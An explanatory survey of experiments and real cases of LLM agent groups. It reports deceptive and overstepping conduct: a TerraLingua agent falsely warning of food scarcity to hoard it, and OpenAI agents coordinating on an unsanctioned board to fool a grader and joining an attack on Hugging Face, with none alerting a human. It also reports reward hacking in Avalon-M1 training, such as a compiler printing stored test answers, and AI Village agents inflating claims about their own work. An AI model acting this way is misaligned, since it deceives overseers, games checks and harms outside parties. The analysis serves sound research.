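No new agent joined any of the five towns in the first Emergence World, so a custom could not pass to another generation. Paolo and colleagues built TerraLingua so that customs could pass between generations. Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 squares with 50 units of energy and at most 100 time steps to live. They eat, move, talk to neighbours, and give or take energy. They can also use energy to make a new agent, which inherits a slightly altered copy of its parent's personality settings.

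An agent normally keeps only a short note to itself from one step to the next. But it can also leave an artifact, a named piece of text that stays in the world after the agent dies. Other agents can read, change, carry or destroy artifacts. Every agent uses the same frozen 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek.

TerraLingua is a better experiment than Emergence World in one important way. Paolo and colleagues ran eight versions five times each, and most versions changed only one thing. A run could last up to 3,000 steps. These are the averages for six of them:

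| Version | Steps until the population died out or the run ended | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents cannot see artifacts | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps, and food is plentiful | 419 | 3.7 |

When the prompt encouraged creativity, agents wrote almost twice as much, neglected food and reproduction, and died out after little more than one lifetime.

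Agents were also more aggressive and territorial when food was plentiful, and Paolo and colleagues conclude that moderate scarcity promotes cooperation. They may be right, but the version with plentiful food also gave agents a longer view of the past. The longer view on its own more than halved the population's survival, so we can't tell how much of the aggression came from the food.

Cognizant, whose laboratory built TerraLingua, contrasts it in *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where little lasts long enough to shape later behaviour. Cognizant's examples of artifacts that agents left for others include records of their paths, attempts to govern and farewell messages. Some artifacts were dishonest. For example, one agent posted a warning that food was scarce in the south, and its reasoning shows that it did so to keep the others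 away while it collected the food itself.

### Names, majorities and fish

Simulated towns produce good stories, but so much happens at once that it is hard to tell what caused what. Some researchers instead use simulations with almost nothing in them except the interaction between agents.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had agents play a naming game. The program repeatedly pairs two agents from a group of, for example, 24. Each picks a name from a short list, and both score if they pick the same one. No name is better than the others, so the only reason to prefer one is that other agents use it. An agent remembers its last few rounds but doesn't know that it belongs to a larger group. Even so, whole groups settle on a single name.

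However, some names win far more often than others. When the choice was between Q and M, groups settled on M in all 40 runs. X beat Y and Alice beat Bob in all 40 runs too, but F beat J in only 24 of 40. If each group were equally likely to settle on either name, all 40 would agree in about one in 550 billion sets of 40 runs. The 24–16 split is unremarkable, because a result at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

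Ashery and colleagues found that such a collective bias can appear even when a single agent with no history shows no preference. This could happen if agents give up one name slightly more easily than the other after a failed round. The difference might be too small to notice in one agent, but it could grow over hundreds of rounds because each switch makes further switches in the same direction more likely. Testing an agent alone may therefore not reveal what a group of its copies will do.

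*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an even simpler set-up, from a 2026 study by De Marzo and colleagues. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents see what all the others have chosen and choose again. They have no memory and earn no reward for agreeing, and the prompt doesn't mention the majority. Most of the ten models tested still tended to adopt the more popular option.

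De Marzo and colleagues found that every model followed the same law as atoms lining up in a magnet, with only one number differing between models. They call this number the majority force. In the standard version of the magnet model, if m is the majority's share minus the minority's, an agent picks the majority's option with probability

½ × (1 + tanh(βm)),

where β is the majority force. Suppose a group is split 60 to 40, so that m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent joins the majority with probability 55%, which is less than 60%, and the lead tends to shrink. If β is 2, the probability is 69% and the lead grows. The turning point is β = 1.

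The same formula explains why large groups are less likely to agree completely. With β at 2, an agent facing a unanimous group picks the other option about 1.8% of the time. The chance that every agent sticks with the group's choice in a given round is therefore about 58% for 30 agents, but less than one in ten million for 1,000. In the experiments, the largest group size at which agents could reach full agreement was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and perhaps 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached full agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

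More capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups. Some of these groups exceeded the 150 to 300 people with whom a person can supposedly maintain stable relationships, but the comparison is weak because agreeing on a meaningless option requires no relationships. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

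Agents in these two experiments had no reason to disagree. Piatti and colleagues (2024) gave agents a reason in GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a limited resource, such as fish in a lake. The lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and can then discuss it, and the remaining stock doubles, up to a maximum of 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake recovers completely. If each takes 12, the lake has 80 tonnes at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, which is too little for everyone to take 12 again.

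Most models overfished until the lake collapsed, and even the best prevented this in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication was critical to the successes. The groups also did significantly better when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. This suggests that many of the failures came as much from not working out the long-term consequences as from selfishness.

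Better reasoning doesn't always lead to more cooperation, though. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, agents chose how much to contribute to a common fund and whether to join a group that could punish members who held back. Several models trained to reason at length cooperated less than ordinary models.

### How many of the five tests do they pass?

None of these groups clearly passes all five tests of a society. The entries below are rough judgments, and "not tested" means the study wasn't designed for that test.

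| | Members change each other | Norms last | Labour is divided | Institutions outlast members | Knowledge accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | yes | not tested | assigned | not tested | little |
| Project Sid | yes | a planted religion spread | yes | not tested | little |
| Emergence World | some | yes | mostly assigned | not tested | little |
| Emergence World 2 | claimed | a new language, claimed | unknown | unknown | unknown |
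| TerraLingua | yes | probably | some | perhaps | unclear |
| Naming games | yes | yes | no | not tested | no |
| 1,000 agents | yes | no memory | no | no | no |
| GovSim | yes | in some runs | no | not tested | little |

Agents that respond to each other are common. In Emergence World's mixed town, Grok's agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in a town with only Grok agents. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the law-abiding majority around them. They may be right, but Grok had only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, so the two groups also had a different mix of jobs.

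The influence in the other direction has been exaggerated. Donmez reports that Claude's agents, peaceful on their own, began to steal and coerce when they lived alongside agents built on other models. The paper records three such acts in 8,168 actions, all by one agent against a neighbour that had burned down its home. This looks more like retaliation than adopting a new norm. It is also unclear how many fires the neighbour set, because the paper gives 28 arsons in one place and 56 in another.

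Lasting norms are clearest in the naming games, where a group keeps its convention unless a committed minority overturns it. The agents in Claude's town added 32 articles to the constitution, but that count is a poor measure of norms because it doesn't show whether anybody obeyed the articles.

Most of the division of labour in Emergence World came from the prompt, which gives each agent a job. TerraLingua's prompt doesn't assign jobs, but in some runs agents wrote guides telling adventurous agents to explore and careful ones to plan routes. The researchers had given the agents those personalities but had not suggested dividing work by them. Signs of divided labour were weakest when agents could not see artifacts, which suggests that writing things down helped.

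An institution can outlast its members only if new members join. In the mixed town of Emergence World, the survivors voted to create an agent called Lux, set up a welcome protocol, and published a letter to the newcomer. The town's records listed the proposal as carried out, but Lux never appeared.

TerraLingua has a more promising example. Late in one run, an agent created an artifact ordering all agents to report to a certain square. Others answered with manifestos for freedom, several of which repeated the same Chinese phrase about escaping orders and commands. Another artifact demanding obedience appeared 187 steps after the first. Agents live for at most 100 steps, so everyone alive at the start of the dispute had died by then. A later agent may have thought of giving orders independently, since all the agents use the same model. But the repeated phrase suggests that at least the rebels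 were copying each other.

It is hardest to judge whether TerraLingua's agents accumulated knowledge. In the standard version, the longest chain of artifacts building on earlier ones averaged 175 links, so agents did reuse old texts. But only about one artifact in 250 scored above 3 out of 5 for novelty. More importantly, populations that couldn't see artifacts lasted about a third longer than those that could. Paolo and colleagues think these populations lasted longer because their agents had less to read. If so, the accumulated texts did more harm than good, at least for survival.

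A more direct test would compare fresh agents in a world full of old artifacts with fresh agents in a world without any. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they gave Voyager's skill library to AutoGPT, which then performed better.

The TerraLingua findings also depend on another language model, Claude, which read the logs, labelled behaviour as cooperation or hierarchy, and decided which artifacts descended from which. Such labels can be wrong. In Emergence World, a model flagged 28 deceptions in the mixed town, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only 12 when they checked the records. Seven were not deceptions. Some of the flagged agents had truthfully accused others of theft or arson.

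### Are the agents replaying human text?

Much of what happened in these worlds fits the replay explanation, because the agents' institutions looked familiar and appeared very early.

On the first day in Claude's town, the agents passed twelve measures. One taxed agents for inaction, and another required public claims to be testable. Both closely paraphrased what the agents had been told. The agent that proposed the tax had the role of resource strategist and was instructed to push for taxes and penalties because "The economy should punish inaction and reward impact." The town's original constitution already required evidence for any claim of discovery or progress. Other measures may have been more original.

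Some of the violence also came from the prompts. In Grok's town, the first punch hit an agent whose role was to "manufacture productive conflict", and its prompt suggested physical confrontation as one method. Its instructions also call complacency the enemy, and it shouted about complacency as it punched back, so at least its side of the fight was not emergent.

TerraLingua's standard prompt gives much less direction, but its agents still behaved in familiar ways almost immediately. At step 4, one declared control of an area. At step 23, another created an "Energy Sharing Hub" that agents could supposedly activate to transfer 10 units of energy. The hub did nothing, because artifacts in TerraLingua are only text and agents cannot activate them. The agent had described the kind of device people write about. The farewell messages that Cognizant reads as attempts to leave a legacy also have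 a simple explanation, since the prompt tells agents how long they have left and human writing is full of last words.

Replay can't be the whole explanation, because agents' surroundings also affect their behavior. In TerraLingua, hiding the artifacts left the model and its training data unchanged, but agents became less altruistic and formed more and smaller groups. When Grok's agents moved from their own town to the mixed one, they broke far fewer rules, though part of the change may have come from their roles.

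In Emergence World, the largest differences came from changing the model while keeping the prompt the same. Five towns with the same rules and roles ended very differently, so the prompt alone does not determine the result. But this is not good evidence that the towns developed societies of their own. If Claude's town is orderly and Grok's collapses every time, the most likely cause is what the companies built into the models before the simulation began. A society shaped by its own history should turn out differently across runs, even with the same model.

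In the naming games, a preference for M over Q can't be a copy of a human institution, because people have no custom of choosing between them. The agents reach agreement by interacting, but which name wins seems to depend mostly on the model. In all four pairs, the letter that comes first in the alphabet won more often, and when groups could choose among all 26 letters, they settled on A. Perhaps the models learned from human text to prefer whatever usually comes first. F and J was the only pair for which different groups regularly ended up with different conventions, as one would expect if accidents in each group's history decided the outcome.

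De Marzo's experiment is similar. No text indicates which meaningless option an agent should choose, but people often side with the majority, and a model could easily have picked up that habit in pretraining. When hundreds of agents interact, the habit leads them to agree. A simple inherited tendency can therefore have large collective effects that nobody specified, without the agents inventing anything.

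For the richer worlds, researchers could run a useful control by giving one model the prompts for all ten residents and asking it to predict the town's first laws and quarrels. If its predictions were poor and repeated runs of the town diverged, that would be much stronger evidence for a society than any constitution the agents have written so far.

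## What have agents done together on real networks?

Agents have also interacted on real networks, where no researcher wrote the rules of their environment. Three cases are well documented, and the agents were far more organised in some than in others. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, they wrote millions of comments but had little visible effect on each other. In AI Village, up to 27 agents have worked on shared goals with mixed results. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found each other and, within days, built a working organisation for a purpose nobody had approved.

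### Who is on Moltbook?

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works much like the discussion site Reddit. Agents write posts, comment, vote and form communities called submolts, while people can only read. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, put the number of registered agents at about 2.6 million.

Only around 1% of the headline number of agents talked to others in the first weeks. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers the network's first month of activity, which included 148,335 agents and 3.16 million comments. That is about 21 comments per agent, but the paper reports an average of 137.8, which is possible only if about 23,000 agents wrote all the comments. *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) supports this, with 22,651 commenters in its own collection.

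Agents use Moltbook through accounts, which may include a persona description and a link to a human owner's X account. In Feng and colleagues' data, 39% of agents had a persona and 35% had a listed owner. Somebody outside Moltbook has to set up each agent, and can steer it by choosing its model, writing its initial instructions or directly asking it to post something. It is hard to tell from a post how much of it an owner asked for. Feng and colleagues cite an analysis by Ning Li, who used the timing of posts to separate human-influenced from autonomous activity and concluded that people had started many of the things that went viral.

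*Agents in the Wild* covers 27,269 agents on Moltbook that produced 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments over nine days. Within three to five days, their posts contained systems of government, economies, tribal identities and organised religion. The study calls this spontaneous, but the agents' owners may have suggested some of it. The quick appearance of such familiar institutions also fits the replay explanation.

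The agents interacted much less than the posts suggest. Only 4.1% of their interaction was reciprocal, 88.8% of comments were shallow, and the agents that discussed consciousness most interacted least.

### Do Moltbook's agents respond to each other?

Shekkizhar and Earle checked whether comments were related to the posts above them. For about 50,000 comments, they compared the vocabulary a comment shared with its own post with the vocabulary it shared with ten random posts. They found that 65% of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their own post.

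A comment can discuss a post in different words, so the analysis also compared meanings. Of the comments that shared no content words with their post, 29% were still related to it in meaning. The 65% figure therefore overstates how many comments were irrelevant, but most of the comments that looked generic were generic.

Later comments in long threads added little new. By the fifteenth comment under a post, only about a third of the words were new to the thread. Some repetition would occur in any conversation, because people reuse common words too. The agents also rarely answered one another. Only 5% of comments replied to other comments, and the rest replied to the post.

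A language model then judged 2,000 of the comments and classified 28% as spam and 22% as off-topic. These percentages are not reliable estimates for Moltbook as a whole because Shekkizhar and Earle chose fixed numbers of relevant and irrelevant comments for the sample.

Feng and colleagues found that 65.6% of Moltbook posts received no comments, another figure that makes the site look emptier than it was. Automated-looking messages for trading a token called mbc-20 made up 57.2% of all posts, including 356,389 on 9 February alone. If none of these got a comment, only about a fifth of the other posts went unanswered.

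### Does living on Moltbook change an agent?

Li and colleagues looked for socialization, by which they mean changes in an agent's behaviour that come from sustained interaction with other agents. Most of their tests convert each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

The first test was for convergence. After the first few days, the average embedding of a day's posts hardly changed, but individual posts remained very different from one another. Agents kept introducing new phrases and dropping old ones, and clusters of similar posts did not get tighter. The stable average is weak evidence of shared culture, because tens of thousands of posts a day would produce one even if no agent read any other agent's posts.

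The tests of adaptation are more informative:

- Change over time. For each agent with at least ten posts, the researchers compared the earlier half with the later half. Most agents changed only modestly and in scattered directions, and they were as likely to move away from Moltbook's average as towards it.
- Votes. The researchers took ten posts by an agent and picked out the 30% with the best scores and the 30% with the worst. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the successful ones and away from the failures.
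- Comments. After an agent commented on a post, the researchers checked whether its next twenty posts resembled that post more than its previous twenty had.

For votes, they calculated

net progress = (d(next, worst) − d(now, worst)) − (d(next, best) − d(now, best)),

where d is the distance between the average embeddings of two sets of posts. A positive value means that the agent followed the votes. The values centred on zero, and their spread looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. In the comment test, agents moved no closer to the posts they had commented on than to random posts from the same day. Without that last comparison, two agents writing about the same news would look as if one had influenced the other.

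No agent stayed influential, either. Li and colleagues ranked agents each day with PageRank, which gives an agent more weight when highly ranked agents respond to it. The top agents' share of the total weight fell sharply after the first few days. A handful still stood out on any given day, but which ones did changed from day to day. When the researchers asked on Moltbook who or what was influential, the agents did not agree and often referred to things that did not exist.

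Li and colleagues conclude that scale and dense interaction are not enough to produce socialization. Their results support this for the period they studied, which ended within a month of the launch. Their tests mainly measure what agents write about and how they phrase it, so an agent that had learned to trust some neighbours more than others would probably look unchanged.

Feng and colleagues seem to disagree, since they find that agents respond strongly to upvotes. As part of their evidence, they report that the most popular agents wrote about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one, compared with about 35% for agents in the middle of the ranking. If an agent's most upvoted post were equally likely to be any of its n posts, the expected share after it would be (n − 1)/2n, which is 33% for an agent with three posts and close to 50% for one with many. The observed effect is therefore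 modest. Continued posting could also be the cause of the upvotes, because it gives agents more chances to collect them.

They also found that 71% of the agents they tested wrote posts that were less like their stated persona after their most upvoted post. But an agent that joined the token trading on 9 February would show the same change even if upvotes had no effect on it. Li and colleagues compared real votes with shuffled ones, so their result is better evidence on whether votes change what agents write.

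The best evidence for shared norms on Moltbook is the reaction to the token messages. In submolts unrelated to trading, Feng and colleagues found 886 different posts discussing the messages, 305 of them complaints. Some came from submolts that the messages had never reached. This looks like agents defending a norm, but complaints about spam are also common on human forums, and 305 posts out of a million is not much enforcement.

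### What has AI Village got done?

AI Village is far smaller, but its agents work toward goals. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do, runs models from several companies in a shared environment. According to Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the agents can do anything a person with a computer can, including sending emails, building websites and posting on social media. Kozobarich reports that the project has grown from four agents running for two hours a day to 27 running for eight. A goal usually lasts one to three weeks. After every 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to save in its memory file, and it condenses the file when it gets too long.

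The agents finish things, but often not in a form anyone can use. AI Digest's *Create a digital museum of 2025* describes a museum with over 52 exhibits, only six of which appeared on its public hub. In AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!*, the agents elected DeepSeek-V3.2 leader after a three-way tie and a runoff. They then released a text-based game after four rounds of emergency fixes, each of which introduced new bugs. Their next project, an archive, got stuck on an isolated machine. Claude wrote both summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes.

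The agents were no more successful at raising money. During a campaign for Doctors Without Borders, one of the agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026), announced that the campaign had raised $115 from three supporters. Kozobarich writes that the agents put more effort into proving that their campaign was genuine than into finding donors. But their rules against contacting strangers made donors harder to find.

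The agents often worked in parallel. In the museum project, each built its own exhibits. When they planned something together, they tended to enlarge the plan instead of dividing it up. When they were offered the chance to have humans carry out a task for them, they chose a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the plan had grown to include time capsules around the world, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones, and one model had drawn a flowchart for handling the data. Each addition made sense given the previous one, but the project collapsed.

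Two other problems bear more directly on whether such groups can become societies. The first is that agents rarely use what others leave behind. They write onboarding guides but don't show them to newcomers, and they record lessons they later have to relearn. They can now search the Village's history, but that has made little difference.

The second is that a false belief can become more firmly held as it spreads. In a game where some agents were secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally confessed in the group chat and then denied it. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but some agents in the group came to doubt the evidence. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

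The agents also offered a benefits checker to the charity Heifer International, which sent a polite and probably automated rejection. They recorded the reply as proof that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling others that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of over 100 million people. In this case, information lasted as it passed between agents, but it became less accurate each time.

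These are an observer's examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

### How did the agents organise themselves in July 2026?

The third case started as a test in early July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that by 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI called highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood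 Research.

**Shared goals.** ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks all wanted to pass anyway. They soon had a way to produce correct answers, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for their methods. They therefore worked together to fool the grader, which was reward hacking by a group. The investigators understand that OpenAI did not run this check. Hundreds of agents were thus trying to get around a check that did not exist, and their false belief in it had become common knowledge in the group.

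**Roles.** About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it its notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator. It sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Nine of 30 agents chosen at random had received work that originated with it. During the attack, other coordinators took over and agents specialised in different parts of the work. In Emergence World, by contrast, the prompt gave every agent its job.

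The agents also made rules. They marked shared resources with an owner, called a HOLD when others should wait, and allowed a VETO on risky steps. When one owner went silent, a teammate who wanted to step in looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and acted only when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. But the rules didn't always work. Another agent gave the board about 40 seconds to veto a more serious step and then went ahead.

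Some experiments could help the group but would probably ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard to take part. When one agent that had promised to do so tried to delay by two hours, another reminded it of its promise and argued that the result would save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the first agent mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but it decided to keep its promise. The investigators could not confirm that it did.

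Several agents did end their own runs this way. Many of these volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they believed that the grader would disqualify them anyway. One reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Others had more to lose, and the agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared to run it but backed out after judging the danger to its own task too great. Still, most agents shared what they found even when it did nothing for their own score, and the investigators noticed no free-riding.

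**Refusals.** Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. One justified continuing partly because its "peers" were doing it. But one agent refused outright, and another limited what it would do. A third asked the group for permission to email an outside researcher, and obeyed when another agent vetoed this as social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

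This group comes closer to passing the five tests of a society than any other in the studies so far. Its members clearly changed each other's behaviour. They divided labour without being told to and built on each other's results. The convention of keeping a personal mailbox also spread. One agent set up a mailbox that nobody used, and another had the same idea a few hours later. The investigators found an agent that looked at a mailbox and copied the convention. Some practices seem to have outlasted their inventors. After the period the investigators studied, another set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted its system for signing messages.

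But all this lasted only days, and the agents may have copied much of it from their training data, since programmers have long used code owners, vetoes, mailboxes and digital signatures. It is more impressive that the agents chose suitable customs without anyone asking and kept adjusting the ones that failed.

The investigators had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the participants, and warn that it may have exaggerated how coordinated the agents were. OpenAI withheld some details, but the investigators say they noted any withheld detail that was important to their conclusions.

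They could not establish how training produced the behaviour, because that question was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which could explain why they accepted each other's assignments so readily. OpenAI has also described agents using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If those agents earned more reward as a result, training would have strengthened the habit, but there is no public evidence on whether they did.

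### Why did the three groups behave so differently?

The groups differed in many ways at once:

| | Moltbook | AI Village | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | about 23,000 commenters in the first weeks | 4, later 27 | about 1,200 |
| Shared task | none | yes, usually open-ended | yes, to get a passing score |
| Shared record | public posts and comments | chat, documents and a searchable history | message board and files |
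| Use of earlier work | little sign of it | rare | frequent |
| Models | unknown mix | mix from several companies | almost all one internal model |

A shared task is the most obvious explanation. Shekkizhar and Earle suggest that Moltbook's comments are so empty partly because the agents have no common task or way to coordinate. In July, by contrast, about 25,000 of the roughly 63,000 ordinary messages addressed a particular agent, usually about work that the sender and recipient were both doing.

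But AI Village has shared tasks too, so a shared task is not sufficient. Perhaps the kind of task matters. The July agents all faced a similar obstacle, and a solution one agent found could help hundreds. An AI Village agent that has to "reduce global poverty" has no clear sign of progress, and other agents' work may not make its own easier.

Coordination also matters on well-defined tasks, though perhaps less than one might expect. Fortune (2025) reports that in Google researchers' experiments with financial analysis, a group of agents under a coordinator did 80% better than a single agent, while a group whose members worked separately in assigned roles did 57% better. The agents achieved most of the gain without a coordinator, but people had already divided the work among them.

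Having a lasting written record doesn't by itself distinguish the three groups, since all of them had one. Li and colleagues blame Moltbook's lack of consensus partly on missing shared social memory, yet old posts remain there for agents to read. The difference is that the July agents used their record. The tasks may explain why. Notes from an agent with exactly the same problem are immediately useful, while the Village's goals change every few weeks, which makes old notes less relevant. If so, shared memory helped the July group a great deal, but its availability alone can't explain why they used it and the Village's agents did not.

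Model strength probably matters too. The July agents could work for days and carry out difficult technical projects, which many of the models on Moltbook presumably could not do. Stronger models might also be better at judging which records to read.

The evidence from the other two cases is weak, however. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that newer models raised less for charity than older ones had a year before. But people could no longer help the agents in the group chat, and the novelty of an AI fundraiser had worn off, so the drop doesn't show that greater capability is unhelpful. On Moltbook, replies to comments shared about four times as much vocabulary with the text they answered as replies to posts did. This suggests that the form of a conversation affects how agents behave even when the mix of models is the same, though the better models may be the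 ones that reply to comments.

Another possible explanation is that nearly all the July agents were copies of one model. They often understood messages that looked too brief for anyone else to follow. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because similar models were working on similar tasks. The Village mixes models with different habits, which could make misunderstandings more likely. Copies might also trust each other more easily, although that would help mistakes spread.

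We can't determine which of these explanations is right from three uncontrolled cases. Only July had a common obstacle, a record that agents used constantly and a population of near-identical, persistent agents, so its success fits all of the explanations equally well. The researchers also measured different things. Nobody has run the tests of Li and colleagues on the July messages, or read the private reasoning of a thousand Moltbook agents. To separate the effects of just task, memory and model strength, someone would need to run all eight combinations of having or lacking each one, several times each.

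The July group is also in the comparison because it succeeded. Other agents had started a message board about five hours earlier, but it attracted far less activity. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, at most 6% of the agents launched joined the main board. Many of the others had tasks they could solve and no reason to look for help. But if around a third of the tasks were impossible, several thousand agents had the same problem as the group, and most of them probably never joined it.

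## What changes when a group of agents is trained together?

Wijk and colleagues could not tell whether training had taught OpenAI's agents to organise as they did in July 2026. Other researchers have trained groups of language-model agents and published how the groups' habits changed during training. The best-documented groups came to appoint lead engineers and to check their own work more often. They also finished much sooner than a single agent that did the same amount of thinking, but their answers were only slightly better.

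### Who earned the reward?

When nine agents repair the calendar program together and the tests pass, the reward doesn't show which agents helped. One agent may have found the bug while another broke two files and a third spent an hour renaming variables. Credit assignment is already hard for a single agent, and in a group each agent's score also depends on what the others did.

If each of the nine agents adds an independent and equally variable amount to the reward, the variance of the total is nine times that of one agent's contribution. Measuring the effect of one agent's choices would therefore take about nine times as many attempts as if that agent worked alone.

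The Chinese company Moonshot avoids much of this problem by training only the coordinator. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moonshot froze the sub-agents of its model Kimi K2.5 because it was unclear how to divide credit among them and training them was unstable. The coordinator learns how to split up a task and which sub-agents to give the parts to, while the sub-agents act like unusually capable tools. According to company figures reported in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 coordinated steps, and its successor K2.6 up to 300 over 4,000. But frozen sub-agents can't learn to write clearer reports or to ask another agent for help.

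Another approach is to estimate each member's share. The obvious estimate is the team's reward minus the reward it would have earned without that member:

shareᵢ = R(team) − R(team without i).

Crediting each agent with the reward that would be lost without it can divide credit badly. If two agents both find a bug, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit. If the repair needs both of them, each gets full credit, and the shares add up to twice the reward. The Shapley value, a standard tool from game theory, instead averages what an agent adds when it joins the team over every possible joining order. It gives each agent half the credit in both cases. But an exact calculation for nine agents needs the results of up to 512 teams. If each team worked for five hours, scoring a single attempt would take over 2,500 hours of team time, so practical methods have to approximate.

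Researchers have mostly tried to divide credit among whole agents or roles. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, 23 attach a reward or credit signal to individual agents and ten to roles. Only one explicitly estimates how much a single message contributed. Zhang also found no method that used reinforcement learning to teach a group when to stop.

The simplest approach is to give every agent the same reward. Zarov and colleagues point to experiments with the video game StarCraft, in which agents that shared their weights and learned only from the team's reward did as well as agents trained with methods designed to divide credit among them. Sharing weights helps because what one agent learns changes all of them. As with a single agent, errors in assigning credit should mostly cancel out over many attempts.

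### How Avalon-M1 learns as a company

Avalon-M1, from the company General Reasoning, is the fullest test so far of rewarding all members alike. The model has 120 billion parameters, which makes it much smaller than the best commercial models. One attempt at a task goes like this:

1. A chief agent, which the scaffold calls the CEO, reads the task and plans an organisation. It can hire up to eight specialists, and it gives each a role and a description of the job.
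2. The agents work at the same time in a shared folder. They have a message board with channels, private messages and an archive for longer documents. Each can also read everything that any colleague has seen or written.
3. The attempt ends when the chief gives a final answer, the environment stops it or time runs out.
4. The training system adds up the reward and compares it with the other attempts at the same task, usually in groups of 16. Every action by every agent in the organisation then gets the same advantage.

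All the agents share one set of weights, so a tester differs from the chief only in the text it has received and written. If a habit makes testers useful, training makes that habit more likely in any later agent that is in a tester's position.

The deadline matters because the reward would otherwise give agents no reason to work in parallel. Suppose one agent would need six hours to make a program pass all 600 of its tests and a team would need three. Both would earn the same reward with unlimited time, but with a two-hour limit and steady progress, the single agent would pass 200 tests and the team would pass 400. Zarov and colleagues chose many environments that reward such partial progress. They raised the limit from two hours to just over five during training, and in a typical update between 35% and 50% of attempts ran until the limit.

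Training lasted 200 updates and drew on 147 environments, including software projects, scientific problems and simulated betting markets. Each update used about 3,200 attempts at first and up to 14,400 later. A fifth of the attempts used a single agent, but groups produced about 90% of the tokens.

The training was autonomous from one attempt to the next, but keeping the whole run going took a lot of human work. The researchers audited the attempts every one to three days and made 305 fixes to the environments, many of them to stop reward hacking. In a task to write a C compiler, one agent's compiler recognised the public test programs and printed stored answers. It scored 1,247, when the best honest attempt had scored 289. In another task, agents were supposed to write a database server in the language Rust, and one submitted a small Rust program that started a server written in Python.

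### What the groups learned

The clearest change was that groups hired more middle managers. In 15 environments where groups build software from scratch, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. For full teams of eight, that is an increase from about one lead for every twelve teams to nearly one per team.

The lead's title went with a difference in how the teams worked. Specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as they read another colleague's, and the chief inspected it 25 times as often as the records of the other specialists. Unlike ordinary managers, the leads did about twice as much building as other specialists and spent only 6.5% of their actions on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. Zarov and colleagues compare this to the "surgical team" in Frederick Brooks's book on software projects, in which one programmer does the main work and everyone else supports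 it.

Opening plans for these projects changed in the same direction. The share that gave each agent a separate component to write fell from 71% early in training to 36% by the end. The share that made one agent responsible for the code while others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%.

The groups learned to do more peer review, in which an agent judges a colleague's work and gives a verdict. The tokens they used on reviews per hour roughly tripled, and the share of hires with a reviewing job doubled from 13% to 26%. The share of attempts with at least one peer review also rose, from 40% to 67%, but this is a poor measure of the change because the average attempt grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours. Longer attempts alone would have raised the share to about 63% if the hourly rate of reviewing had stayed constant.

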